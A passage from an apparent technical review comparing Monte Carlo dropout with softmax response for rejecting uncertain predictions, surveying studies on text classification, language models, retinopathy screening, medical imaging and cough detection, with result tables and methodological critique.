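A perfect order has a refinement of 1, a random order 0.5 on average, and the worst order 0. In one of their examples, a classifier gets six of ten predictions right and its score misranks 7 of the 24 pairs, so its refinement is 0.71. In another, the classifier gets nine right but misranks 7 of the 9 pairs, so its refinement is 0.22. The area under the precision-recall curve, a more familiar measure, is about 0.86 in both cases, because the second classifier's higher accuracy makes up for its bad ranking.

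Refinement is the same as error-detection AUROC except that it gives tied pairs full credit instead of half. A useless score that assigned the same value to every input would therefore have a refinement of 1. Ties should be more common with softmax response, which can round to exactly 1, than with an average over passes, so any effect of ties on the comparison would have favoured softmax response.

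Gu and Hopkins used ten networks for each of six tasks, for a total of 60 trials. They estimate, with 95% confidence, that the mean and the variance each beat softmax response in 62% to 85% of trials. The midpoint of that range is about 44 wins out of 60.

The interval is calculated as if the 60 trials were independent, although each task accounts for ten of them. The win rate could be the same if dropout won nearly every trial on four tasks and lost most trials on the other two, but the result on a seventh task would then be much harder to predict than the interval suggests. Gu and Hopkins call it a fair question whether GLUE represents language tasks in general.

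A win rate also does not show how large the gain is. A score that gained 0.001 in 44 trials and lost 0.02 in the other 16 would win 73% of the time and still be worse on average. Gu and Hopkins plotted the individual results for each method, but results varied so much between training runs that they found it hard to choose a method by eye. They did not test distribution shift.

The variance did about as well as the mean, whereas on ImageNet it did clearly worse than softmax response. The number of classes may explain the difference, because with two classes and similar logit noise on every input, the variance and the mean reject nearly the same inputs.

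### Seventeen datasets, with and without shift

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*. They used 17 datasets covering three tasks: detecting duplicate sentences, answering questions from a passage, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). They trained BERT on six of the datasets and tested each network on data from the same source, on other datasets for the same task, and on adversarial datasets designed to mislead classifiers.

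The MC dropout score averages 30 forward passes, and the average also determines the prediction, so accuracy can change. The table shows AURC multiplied by 100, with softmax response before each arrow and MC dropout after it.

| Training data | Same source | Other datasets | Adversarial datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (duplicates) | 2.00 → 1.80 | 31.72 → 23.61 | 60.90 → 62.52 |
| MRPC (duplicates) | 6.13 → 5.35 | 40.46 → 38.21 | 63.88 → 65.62 |
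| SQuAD (questions) | 6.71 → 6.00 | 46.73 → 44.35 | 33.69 → 33.05 |
| SNLI (inference) | 2.78 → 2.47 | 23.34 → 23.81 | 32.40 → 32.47 |
| MNLI (inference) | 5.47 → 4.92 | 16.48 → 16.18 | 28.39 → 29.18 |
| DNLI (inference) | 7.36 → 6.69 | 53.59 → 53.67 | 51.85 → 53.24 |

On data from the same source as the training data, MC dropout beat softmax response in all six cases, lowering AURC by between 9% and 13%. On other datasets, it lowered AURC by a quarter for the network trained on QQP and by about 5% for those trained on MRPC and SQuAD. In the three inference cases, it did slightly better than softmax response once and slightly worse twice. On adversarial data, it did worse in five of the six cases.

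Varshney and colleagues conclude that no method "consistently and considerably" outperforms softmax response in all three settings. They attribute dropout's weaker results on adversarial data to the poor accuracy of the individual passes, which carries over into the averaged prediction. In Jaeger and colleagues' image benchmark, the vision transformer also lost accuracy under shift when dropout stayed on. On duplicate detection, however, the weaker adversarial results matter little in practice, because an average selective risk above 60% on a two-class problem is worse than tossing a coin, and neither score makes the classifier usable.

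MC dropout was the best method on duplicate detection, but on natural language inference a method that needs less computation beat it. Varshney and colleagues used held-out labelled examples to train a calibrator, a small separate model that predicts whether the classifier is right. Its inputs were the sentence lengths, the predicted class and the class probabilities from a single pass. On DNLI, a dataset of dialogue sentences, it reduced AURC to 3.88, compared with 6.69 for dropout. The classifier was right 94% of the time when it predicted "entailment" but only 76% of the time when it predicted "neutral". The calibrator could learn this difference, whereas the dropout score does not take the predicted class into account.

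### Variance as the only dropout score

In *The Art of Abstention*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021) found that MC dropout had a higher (worse) AURC than softmax response in 19 of 20 combinations of network and test set, even though they used several of the same tasks as Gu and Hopkins, without distribution shift. Their MC dropout score was the variance of ten passes at a dropout rate of 0.01. They tested two sizes of BERT, a related network called ALBERT, and an LSTM, an older and much smaller design.

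For the smaller BERT, AURC was higher with variance than with softmax response, by 13% on MRPC, 16% on QNLI (matching questions to passages) and 24% and 38% on the two MNLI test sets. For ALBERT on MNLI, it nearly doubled. Xin and colleagues also report the number of misranked pairs divided by n², a measure that Gu and Hopkins later turned into refinement by changing the denominator. Converting Xin and colleagues' figures for the smaller BERT on the first MNLI test set gives a refinement of about 0.80 for softmax response and 0.73 for variance. This large loss comes entirely from ordering, because both scores rank the same predictions.

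Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, compared the mean and the variance. They trained BERT on SQuAD, where each answer is a stretch of text from a given passage. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, which draw on sources such as news articles and web search results. The system gave the same answers whichever score it used, so the differences below come only from how the scores ordered those answers.

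| Score | AURC × 100 | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 20.54 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Mean of 30 passes | 18.35 | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Variance of 30 passes | 28.13 | 24.5% | 15.4% |
| Calibrator, single pass | 18.47 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Calibrator, dropout passes | 17.31 | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect order | 9.64 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At a required accuracy of 80%, using the mean of the passes allowed the system to answer 57% of the questions instead of 48%. The gain is substantial in practice, but the mean closes only a fifth of the AURC gap between softmax response and a perfect ordering.

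Softmax response works especially poorly when familiar and unfamiliar questions are mixed. Among answers with a softmax response of 0.6, about 80% were right on SQuAD but only about 45% on the other datasets. One threshold for both groups therefore accepts too many unfamiliar questions. Kamath and colleagues trained a calibrator to correct this, using 1,600 labelled questions from SQuAD and 1,600 from a different unfamiliar dataset. With a single pass per question, the calibrator did almost as well as the mean of 30 dropout passes. Its advantage over softmax response nearly disappeared when the test questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar.

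The variance did far worse than softmax response, probably for the same reason as on ImageNet. A passage of 150 words contains more than 11,000 possible answer spans, and the network can spread probability over many of them, so even the best answer may have a low probability and therefore a low variance.

### New languages and new sources

In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) tested shift across languages as well as sources. They trained a multilingual version of BERT to tell simple sentences from complex ones in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. They used a dropout rate of 0.3 in training and 20 passes at test time, and repeated the experiment on five splits of the data.

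The repeated passes did not improve error detection on sentences from the same collection. The averaged softmax score had an error-detection AUROC of 0.63 in Arabic, 0.65 in English, 0.62 in French and 0.64 in Russian, compared with 0.64, 0.70, 0.64 and 0.65 for softmax response. These differences are smaller than the standard deviations across splits, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.14.

The results were different on new sources. Khallaf and Sharoff tested the classifier on sentences from Wikipedia, Vikidia (a similar encyclopedia for children), and a set of Spanish news articles with simplified versions. Catalan and Spanish were not among the training languages. The table shows how many percentage points macro F1 rose after the classifier rejected the 15% of sentences it was least sure of. Macro F1 is an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight.

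| Test sentences | Softmax response | Averaged softmax score | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan, encyclopedias | −0.13 | 2.61 | 0.11 |
| English, encyclopedias | 2.56 | 4.64 | 2.88 |
| French, encyclopedias | 2.15 | 2.85 | 1.92 |
| Spanish, encyclopedias | 2.64 | 2.98 | 3.19 |
| Spanish, news | −0.16 | 2.78 | 1.81 |

The averaged softmax score beat softmax response in all five cases. In Catalan, rejecting by softmax response did not help. The news result is weak evidence, because that set has only 334 sentences and the gains varied by about six points between splits. Mutual information was less dependable than the averaged softmax score and beat it only on the Spanish encyclopedia sentences.

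Khallaf and Sharoff describe their setting as noisy but did not add noise in a controlled way, so their results concern changes of source and language. The 20 dropout passes took about 21 seconds per split, compared with 1.6 seconds for softmax response. They recommend softmax response for familiar data in well-resourced languages, where it is nearly as good as the best methods. *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (2022) similarly found that softmax and dropout performed almost equally, though dropout needed at least ten times as much computation. It also warned that softmax remains overconfident where accuracy is low.

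### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different scores as one method. Without distribution shift, Monte Carlo dropout lost clearly only in the trials of Xin and colleagues, who tested only the variance. The mean won most of Gu and Hopkins's trials and all six of Varshney and colleagues' same-source comparisons, but it fell slightly behind softmax response in Khallaf and Sharoff's trials.

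Variance beat softmax response for Gu and Hopkins but lost to it for Xin and colleagues, and the choice of score does not explain the difference. Both groups used BERT, and their tasks overlapped. Xin and colleagues found that variance needed at least 20 passes to match softmax response, so testing it with ten put it at a disadvantage. More passes would explain a tie, but not a win in about 73% of trials. The dropout rate probably does not explain the difference either, because rates above 0.01 made the variance score worse in their tests. Gu and Hopkins also trained for twice as many epochs as usual on half the data, which may have made softmax response more overconfident and easier to beat, but neither group tested this.

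Chance may account for some of the remaining conflict. If dropout wins 73% of independent trials, there is about a one in five chance that it will win on three or fewer of six tasks when one network is trained on each. Varshney and colleagues report a single figure for each combination, with no measure of how it varies between training runs. However, chance is very unlikely to explain 19 losses out of 20.

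The choice of metric makes similar results sound contradictory. Dropout would have a 100% win rate in the same-source results of Varshney and colleagues if wins were counted as Gu and Hopkins count them. The average improvement in AURC is 0.54 percentage points, or about five fewer errors per thousand accepted inputs. Varshney and colleagues judged gains of this size too small to call considerable. Part of the gain may come from better predictions, a source of improvement that Gu and Hopkins's method excludes.

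Dropout improved AURC on same-source inference data by 9% to 11% in relative terms, almost as much as on duplicate detection, so the type of task matters less than it first appears. Dropout looked weak on inference because a calibrator did better there and because dropout's own advantage disappeared on other datasets.

Distribution shift has the largest effect, but its direction depends on the type of shift. Dropout helped when familiar and unfamiliar questions appeared together, and when the sentences came from a new source or language. It mostly hurt on adversarial data, possibly because adversarial examples exploit a misleading cue the network learned in training, such as two sentences sharing nearly all their words. All the stochastic passes use the same trained weights, so they may all rely on that cue and give the same wrong answer.

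### Dropout passes in large language models

Evidence on large language models is limited. Recent studies have turned dropout on in these models, but mostly to train other components or to measure accuracy and calibration. None of the studies below compares dropout passes with softmax response at equal coverage.

One obstacle is that many of these models never trained with dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) note in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that BERT and GPT-2 used a dropout rate of 0.1, while the developers of LLaMA report no dropout. Large models usually see each training text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit. Liu, Bauer and Manning pretrained BERT and two models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters with and without dropout, and the versions without it did better on every measure of language ability in the study.

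The Bayesian justification for Monte Carlo dropout depends on training with randomly dropped units. If a model was trained without dropout, switching it on later does not produce samples from even a rough approximate posterior. Each pass runs the network with some units missing, and the remaining units may have come to depend on them.

The dropout rate also becomes an arbitrary choice, because there is no training rate to copy. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025), which used 100 passes at a rate of 0.1 to guide further training, confirms that mutual information rises with the rate. The size of the supposed epistemic uncertainty thus depends partly on the user's choice of rate. The passes could still help detect errors if answers that change under light dropout are wrong more often. Only experiments can show whether they are, and whether the passes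 catch errors that softmax response misses.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, rule out the Bayesian use of dropout for many popular language models because those models do not include it. They instead add small random noise to the activations in some layers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they sampled ten answers per question from Llama 2 7B and used the entropy of the final answers to detect wrong ones. Adding noise raised the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761 and left accuracy about the same. Both versions sample ten answers, so the comparison is fair in terms of compute. The result suggests that perturbing a model can reveal errors that ordinary sampling misses, but the experiment does not test dropout or use softmax response as the baseline.

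Smaller language models can lose accuracy when dropout stays on at inference. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 models with up to 355 million parameters on a balanced two-class task and ran 100 passes at a dropout rate of 0.1. For ten of the models, single passes were less accurate on average than predictions with dropout off. One version of RoBERTa fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than guessing.

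These figures understate what MC dropout can do, because Caiado and Hahsler scored each pass separately instead of first averaging the probabilities, which can cancel out errors that differ between passes. Their ALBERT results also varied between runs with dropout supposedly off, so something other than dropout may have contributed to that model's drop in accuracy. They did not test rejection.

*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applied dropout to a small classifier that checks a language model's output. Averaging 20 passes raised the classifier's accuracy from 91.3% to 93.2% on 4,500 test examples, removing about a fifth of its errors. This gain in accuracy does not show whether the passes rank the remaining errors better.

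*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) used dropout in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to create artificially uncertain examples, then used them to train probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to recognise uncertainty. The best of these probes had an AUROC of 0.708 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The score came from the probe, and dropout only supplied its training data. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) used MC dropout itself as a baseline for Bayesian adapters on Llama 3.1 8B, but reported accuracy, calibration error and likelihood, not error ranking.

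Another limit is that dropout passes require control over the network's internals, whereas softmax response needs only its output probabilities, as Kamath and colleagues point out. Someone who uses a language model through a company's interface usually cannot switch dropout on.

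## Medical studies that refer uncertain cases to a clinician

When a medical classifier rejects a case, a clinician can examine it instead. Medical papers usually report the referral rate, which is one minus coverage. Computation is less of an obstacle than in the text experiments. A hundred passes on one eye photograph can take a fifth of a second, and specialists' time is much scarcer than computing time, so even a modest improvement in the ordering of cases could justify the passes.

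### The first referral curves

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors do not find it in time. Screening programmes photograph the retina and grade the image for signs of disease. In the first large test of MC dropout on this task, *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) used 35,126 training photographs and 53,576 test photographs from a public Kaggle competition. Clinicians had graded each image from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). Leibig and colleagues turned the grades into two binary tasks, detecting at least mild disease and detecting at least moderate disease.

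The networks had a dropout rate of 0.2 after every convolutional layer. The mean of 100 passes per image was the prediction, and the standard deviation was the rejection score. On the mild-disease task, accuracy was about 87% on all images and at least 90% on those left after the 20% with the highest standard deviation were referred. Out of every 100 images, the network gets about 13 wrong, and about 8 of those errors, more than half, are among the 80 images that are not referred. The 20 referred images contain about 5 errors, about twice the 2.6 expected in a random 20.

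Leibig and colleagues mainly measured disease AUC, the chance that a random diseased image gets a higher disease probability than a random healthy one. They also tested the networks on Messidor, a separate set of 1,200 photographs.

| Test images and task | No referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, mild disease | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle, moderate disease | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
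| Messidor, mild disease | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor, moderate disease | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

For comparison, they ranked images by the entropy of a single output with dropout turned off, which gives the same order as softmax response in a two-class task. Referral by this entropy improved disease AUC less than referral by the dropout score. On the Kaggle mild-disease task, it did worse than random referral at referral rates up to about 30%.

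Disease AUC is a poor guide to how many errors remain after referral, so that result is weaker evidence for dropout than it looks. Suppose four diseased images have disease probabilities of 0.95, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.02, and six healthy ones have 0.58, 0.55, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, the network gets seven of the ten right and has a disease AUC of 0.75. Referring the four images closest to 0.5 raises accuracy to five out of six but lowers disease AUC to 0.50, because it removes two diseased images that ranked above every healthy one and keeps the diseased image that the network confidently missed, at 0.02. A score can therefore reduce the error rate even when it does worse than random referral on disease AUC.

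Two findings in the same study also limit the claim for dropout. The entropy of the averaged probability worked about as well as the standard deviation, so the benefit did not require measuring disagreement between passes directly. Leibig and colleagues took their starting weights from a competition network that had dropout only in its last layers, and for that network the ordinary softmax output from a single pass was a usable score.

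The dropout score's referrals made clinical sense. Clinicians had graded some patients as having one diseased eye and one healthy eye. In the mild-disease task, with a cut-off of 0.2 on the standard deviation, images from these patients made up nearly 20% of the referred group but only about 8% of the rest, although the network saw one eye at a time. The score was less useful for detecting images that did not show retinas. ImageNet photographs had higher uncertainty on average than retinal images, but the two groups overlapped because the network was also uncertain about many retinas.

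### The same networks with and without passes

In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) ran a cleaner comparison on the moderate-disease task. They trained nine networks from different random seeds, each with about 2.5 million parameters and a dropout rate of 0.2. They scored each network twice, once with a single deterministic pass and once with the predictive entropy of 100 averaged dropout passes. Besides the Kaggle images, they used photographs from APTOS 2019, a dataset from India with different patients and cameras. The table gives the percentage accuracy on images not referred to a clinician.

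| Test images | Referral by | All kept | 70% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | single pass | 84.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Kaggle | 100 dropout passes | 84.5 | 87.1 | 91.3 |
| Kaggle | random choice | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.8 |
| India | single pass | 76.5 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| India | 100 dropout passes | 78.6 | 79.9 | 84.1 |
| India | random choice | 76.9 | 76.4 | 76.9 |

On the Kaggle images, accuracy before referral is almost equal, so the 5.2-point gap at half coverage comes from the ordering of cases. The standard errors for these images are at most 0.7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On the Indian images the gap is 6.6 points, but about two of those points were present before any referral. Few dropout experiments show such a large improvement in ordering.

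Filos and colleagues conclude that methods do much better when they also capture epistemic uncertainty, which a single pass cannot do. Their experiment does not isolate epistemic uncertainty as the cause of the improvement. With two classes, predictive entropy depends only on the averaged probability, so disagreement between passes can affect how cases are ranked only by changing that average.

Disagreement between the passes may have produced the gain, since noisy logits pull the average probability towards 0.5. But averaging can also help because the deterministic run only approximates the average of all the thinned networks. If the approximation is poor, averaging could improve the ranking even when the passes disagree equally on every image. Ranking the images by expected entropy from the same passes, which leaves out their disagreement, would be one way to distinguish these explanations.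 If expected entropy worked as well as predictive entropy, disagreement would not be the source of the gain. Filos and colleagues did not report this comparison.

The single-pass baseline is also surprisingly weak. Referring half the Kaggle images by softmax confidence raised accuracy by 1.9 points, while random referral raised it by 0.6. In most of the image and text experiments, softmax response was far better than random. About 81% of the Kaggle test images show no sight-threatening disease, so a network that always gave that answer would be nearly as accurate as these networks, which reached 84%. Softmax response might have done better with a stronger classifier.

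### A larger benchmark with a stronger network

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022), by several of the same researchers, tested this with a ResNet-50, which has about ten times as many parameters as the earlier network. They tuned each method separately, trained it from six random seeds, and used five passes per image for MC dropout. The score was again predictive entropy. They trained on the Kaggle images, which come from the United States, and tested on those and on the Indian ones. The figures are again accuracy in percent.

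| Test images | Referral by | No referral | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | single pass | 88.6 | 95.9 | 96.5 |
| United States | 5 dropout passes | 90.9 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| India | single pass | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| India | 5 dropout passes | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |

The deterministic network now gains 7.3 points when it refers half the American images. Dropout is still ahead by 2.3 points before referral and 1.5 points after, so its lead no longer grows with referral. The relative error rates favor dropout slightly more. It makes 20% fewer errors than the deterministic network before referral and 37% fewer on the half it keeps, which suggests that it also ranks images by uncertainty slightly better, in addition to being more accurate.

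We can compare the two studies by using their accuracies to calculate the share of all errors that falls in the referred half. Random referral would catch 50% of errors.

| Network and test images | Single pass | Dropout passes |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, United States | 56% | 72% |
| Small network, India | 52% | 63% |
| ResNet-50, United States | 82% | 86% |
| ResNet-50, India | 55% | 55% |

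With the stronger network, a ResNet-50, most of dropout's advantage over a single pass disappears because the single pass is much better. On the American images, one pass of the ResNet-50 catches more errors than 100 passes of the small network.

A hospital would most need a reliable score on the Indian images, and neither method provides one there. Referring 70% of the patients with dropout raises accuracy by 1.4 points. Disease AUC before referral does not predict this problem, since it is higher on the Indian images (0.940) than on the American ones (0.914). It falls to 0.874 when half the patients are referred and to 0.653 when 70% are. As in the ten-image example, accuracy can rise slightly while disease AUC falls sharply. Referral did help a network with a separate Gaussian distribution for each weight. Its accuracy on the Indian images started lower, at 84.1%, but reached 92.7% when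 70% of them were referred.

Band and colleagues also tested a shift in severity. They trained on images with at most moderate disease and tested on 3,524 images of severe or advanced disease, all of which the network should classify as diseased. With MC dropout, accuracy on the remaining images reached 100% at a referral rate of about 50%. The deterministic network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to reach the same accuracy, because it gave low uncertainty to many of the cases it missed. Such errors are the most harmful kind in screening because no clinician then looks at the image. This is the best result for dropout in the benchmark. However, because every image has the same correct answer, a method that leans more towards "diseased" on these images would also score better.

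### One training recipe for both scores

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, point out that Band and colleagues trained the deterministic baseline in that benchmark without dropout, so comparing it with MC dropout mixes the effect of dropout training with the effect of multiple passes. Bernhardt and colleagues trained all their own networks with dropout and turned it on at test time only for the MC dropout scores.

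The researchers used six datasets: the same retinopathy images, chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia, breast ultrasound scans, and three sets of very small images (colon tissue, kidney cells and abdominal CT slices). For each dataset, they trained five networks with a dropout layer at a rate of 0.1 after every layer of weights. They used ten passes and saw no notable improvement from more. Their main measure was error-detection AUROC.

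No method, including MC dropout, consistently beat softmax response. All did much better than chance, with AUROCs above 0.75 on every dataset, but they missed many errors at a false-alarm rate of 20%. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other architectures and got the same result.

The passes also barely changed the classifiers' performance. On the retinopathy images, disease AUC was 0.899 with and without them. In the benchmark of Band and colleagues, it was 0.914 for MC dropout and 0.874 for the network trained without dropout. Much of that gap may come from training with dropout, in which case a hospital could keep the benefit while running a single pass. The two studies used different settings, so this is only a likely explanation.

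It also leaves the large gap in Filos and colleagues' experiment unexplained, because they too used the same networks for both scores. Dropout training alone does not seem to ruin the single pass, since softmax response worked well on Bernhardt and colleagues' networks, which had dropout throughout. Those networks were ResNets with half the dropout rate, though, and either difference could matter.

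### Four biomedical tasks under shift

Bernhardt and colleagues did not test deliberate distribution shifts, but Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) did in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, which extended the FD-Shifts approach of Jaeger and colleagues to medicine. They call a wrong prediction a "silent failure" when its confidence score is too high for it to be rejected. Their four tasks used chest X-rays, dermoscopy photographs of skin lesions, fluorescence microscopy images of cells, and CT scans of lung nodules. They trained all their networks with dropout and averaged each result over three runs.

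The table gives AURC in percent, for softmax response before each arrow and for the averaged softmax score after it. "New source" means images from other clinics or other laboratory batches. "New variants" means lesion or nodule types missing from the training data.

| Task | No shift | Corrupted images | New source | New variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 15.3 → 14.9 | 18.6 → 17.9 | 23.1 → 22.1 | not tested |
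| Skin lesions | 0.544 → 0.544 | 0.913 → 0.913 | 0.799 → 0.799 | 49.3 → 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 → 12.6 | 55.6 → 56.5 | 32.4 → 31.8 | not tested |
| Lung nodules | 6.69 → 5.80 | 8.18 → 7.13 | not tested | 12.1 → 11.5 |

Bungert and colleagues found the averaged softmax score to be the best method overall. Its largest gain is on lung nodules without shift, where AURC falls by 13%. On chest X-rays without shift, AURC falls by less than 3%. AURC also falls when predictions are more accurate, so better ordering of cases may account for only part of these small gains.

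In the skin-lesion row, softmax response, the averaged softmax score, predictive entropy and expected entropy have identical values in every column. We would expect this if the passes barely differed from the deterministic run, for instance because dropout was very weak or inactive, so the row provides little evidence about MC dropout. The value of 49.3 for new variants means that almost half the accepted predictions are wrong on average, which is close to chance for a two-class task.

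Dropout slightly worsened the results on corrupted microscopy images. On chest X-rays, it improved the results for brightened images but worsened them for darkened ones at every intensity, a difference that isn't visible in the average. Bungert and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in other scores between two variants of one shift. A hospital that tested its system on overexposed X-rays could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about underexposed ones.

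Unlike Filos and colleagues, they reported expected entropy, which leaves out the disagreement between passes, so their results help show whether that disagreement makes the passes useful. Without shift, it made almost no difference. Predictive entropy and expected entropy both had an AURC of 15.1 on chest X-rays. On microscopy, predictive entropy had 13.2 and expected entropy 13.3. On lung nodules, expected entropy was slightly better, at 5.68 against 5.80. On new nodule variants, predictive entropy was better, at 11.5 against 11.9. These are small differences from three runs, but they give little support to the idea that the gain comes from epistemic uncertainty.

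### Deferring brain scans

Some recent studies use MC dropout without comparing it to softmax response. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that sorts brain MRI images into three tumour types or "no tumour" and defers the least certain cases to a radiologist. The rejection score is the predictive entropy of 20 passes. Sharma trained a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 from five seeds each, with dropout (rate 0.3) only in the last few layers.

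The 98.9% accuracy reported for an earlier version of the system was inflated. About a third of the 7,200 images were near-copies of others, and a random split had put copies of training images into the test set. When Sharma grouped near-identical images and kept each group on one side of the split, accuracy fell to 96.2% for the transformer and 96.4% for the ResNet.

Deferring the most uncertain 5% of cases raised accuracy on the rest to 98.0% for both networks. For the transformer, 56 of the 1,112 test images go to the radiologist, and errors fall from about 43 to about 21. The transformer had misclassified roughly two in five of the deferred images, which account for about half of all its errors. This rate would be useful in a clinic if it held there.

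The average AURC was about 0.010 for both networks, but it varied widely between seeds. Two of the ResNets had the same accuracy, 96.49%, but AURCs of 0.0027 and 0.0204. A few confident errors probably caused this difference. With 1,112 images, an error on the most confident prediction adds about 0.007 to AURC, so errors on the three most confident predictions could explain the whole difference. Traub and colleagues object to this sensitivity. The variation also means that retraining the same system could produce a network with several errors that no practical threshold would catch.

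The study does not show that the passes were necessary. Sharma first tried an extra output that learned to predict confidence, but it failed because it gave almost the same value for every image. Softmax response would have been a more natural baseline, but the study does not report a risk-coverage curve for it. All the images come from one public collection without patient identifiers, so slices from the same patient's scan may appear in both the training and test data. Sharma notes that this could make the deferral results too optimistic.

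### Mistakes on which all the passes agree

Among these studies, MC dropout failed most strikingly on sound recordings. In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty scores could make a cough detector reliable enough for home monitoring. They used an existing network without changing its weights. Most of their tests used Coswara, a collection of recordings that volunteers made on their own devices. Coughs make up 22% of the recordings. The network classifies a recording as a cough when the cough probability is above 0.7.

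Solkhan and colleagues tested a network that classified 78.2% of the Coswara test recordings correctly. They ran 20 dropout passes and ranked the recordings by predictive entropy. Wrong predictions had lower average entropy (0.451) than correct ones (0.571), so keeping only the half of the recordings with the lowest entropy reduced accuracy to 60.4%. On ESC-50, a cleaner set of everyday sounds, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 95.3%.

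The Coswara figures imply that the network was 96% accurate on the rejected half. It made about 22 errors per 100 recordings, 20 of them in the half it kept. Errors were more common among the recordings the score rated as more certain, so rejecting the most certain recordings would have worked far better.

Most of the errors are false alarms. At the reported precision and recall, the network produces about 18 false alarms and 4 missed coughs per 100 recordings, so at least 16 of the false alarms are in the half that the system keeps. When Solkhan and colleagues listened to a sample of 186 false alarms, 61% turned out to be speech, such as people counting or reciting letters, because the network classifies short, sharp syllables as coughs.

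To see why the passes do not expose such a mistake, suppose 100 units each add 0.06 to the logit for "cough" when the input is a spoken letter. The logit is 6, which gives "cough" a probability of 0.998. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the linear-layer formula gives the logit a standard deviation of 0.3, so most passes have logits between 5.4 and 6.6, or probabilities between 0.995 and 0.999. Every pass predicts "cough", the average probability is close to 1, and mutual information is close to zero.

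Dropout checks whether the answer stays the same when some units are removed. Here it does, because many units respond to the same misleading feature. Detecting the mistake would take a set of weights that treats the sound differently, and randomly dropping units from one trained network may never produce it. Solkhan and colleagues found that mutual information was almost zero for right and wrong answers alike. When the passes agree this closely, their average is nearly the same as a single pass, so softmax response would have ranked the recordings in much the same order. The failure is not specific to MC dropout, but the extra passes did not correct it.

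A score based on the network's internal representation did better. Solkhan and colleagues measured the Mahalanobis distance from each recording to the coughs that the network had correctly detected in a separate validation set. Among recordings that the network classified as coughs, this distance separated false alarms from real coughs with an AUROC of 0.86. In FD-Shifts, the same kind of distance was poor at finding errors on familiar tissue images. It probably works here because many of the errors are unfamiliar sounds, so detecting errors is nearly the same task as detecting unfamiliar inputs. Choosing a threshold was harder. The threshold that gave an F1 score of 82% on the validation recordings gave only 34% on the test recordings.

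### How much the 0.7 threshold contributes

Entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5, but this network's decision threshold is 0.7. Suppose three recordings have cough probabilities of 0.72, 0.69 and 0.50. The network classifies the first as a cough and the other two as not a cough. If the probabilities are right, these classifications have a 28%, 69% and 50% chance of being wrong, respectively. The second recording should therefore be rejected first, but ranking by entropy would reject the third first.

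The threshold also limits the entropy of false alarms. Any recording that the network calls a cough has a probability above 0.7, and so an entropy below 0.611 nats, while a "not cough" answer can reach 0.693, the maximum for two classes. False alarms make up more than four fifths of the errors, so part of the entropy gap between right and wrong answers follows from the threshold alone.

Bernhardt and colleagues had the same problem because they had also moved the threshold away from 0.5 on their two-class tasks. For those tasks, they left out the dropout entropy score and used the probability of the class the network chose. The recording at 0.69 has a confidence of 0.31 by this measure, which correctly marks it as the riskiest of the three.

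Moving the threshold to 0.5 would change answers only for recordings with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7. These all have high entropy, so the half that the system keeps can include them only if more than half of all recordings lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The study's calibration results show an average confidence of about 0.95 in the ordinary run, so at most 18% of its recordings can lie in that range. If the averaged passes are similar, as Solkhan and colleagues report, the kept half would be about 60% accurate at either threshold.

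The threshold therefore affects accuracy on all recordings more than accuracy on the most certain half. If 10 of every 100 recordings lay between 0.5 and 0.7, and 9 of those were not coughs, a threshold of 0.5 would lower the overall accuracy from 78.2% to 70.2%. Keeping only the most certain half would then lower accuracy by about 10 points instead of 18, but all the confident false alarms would remain.

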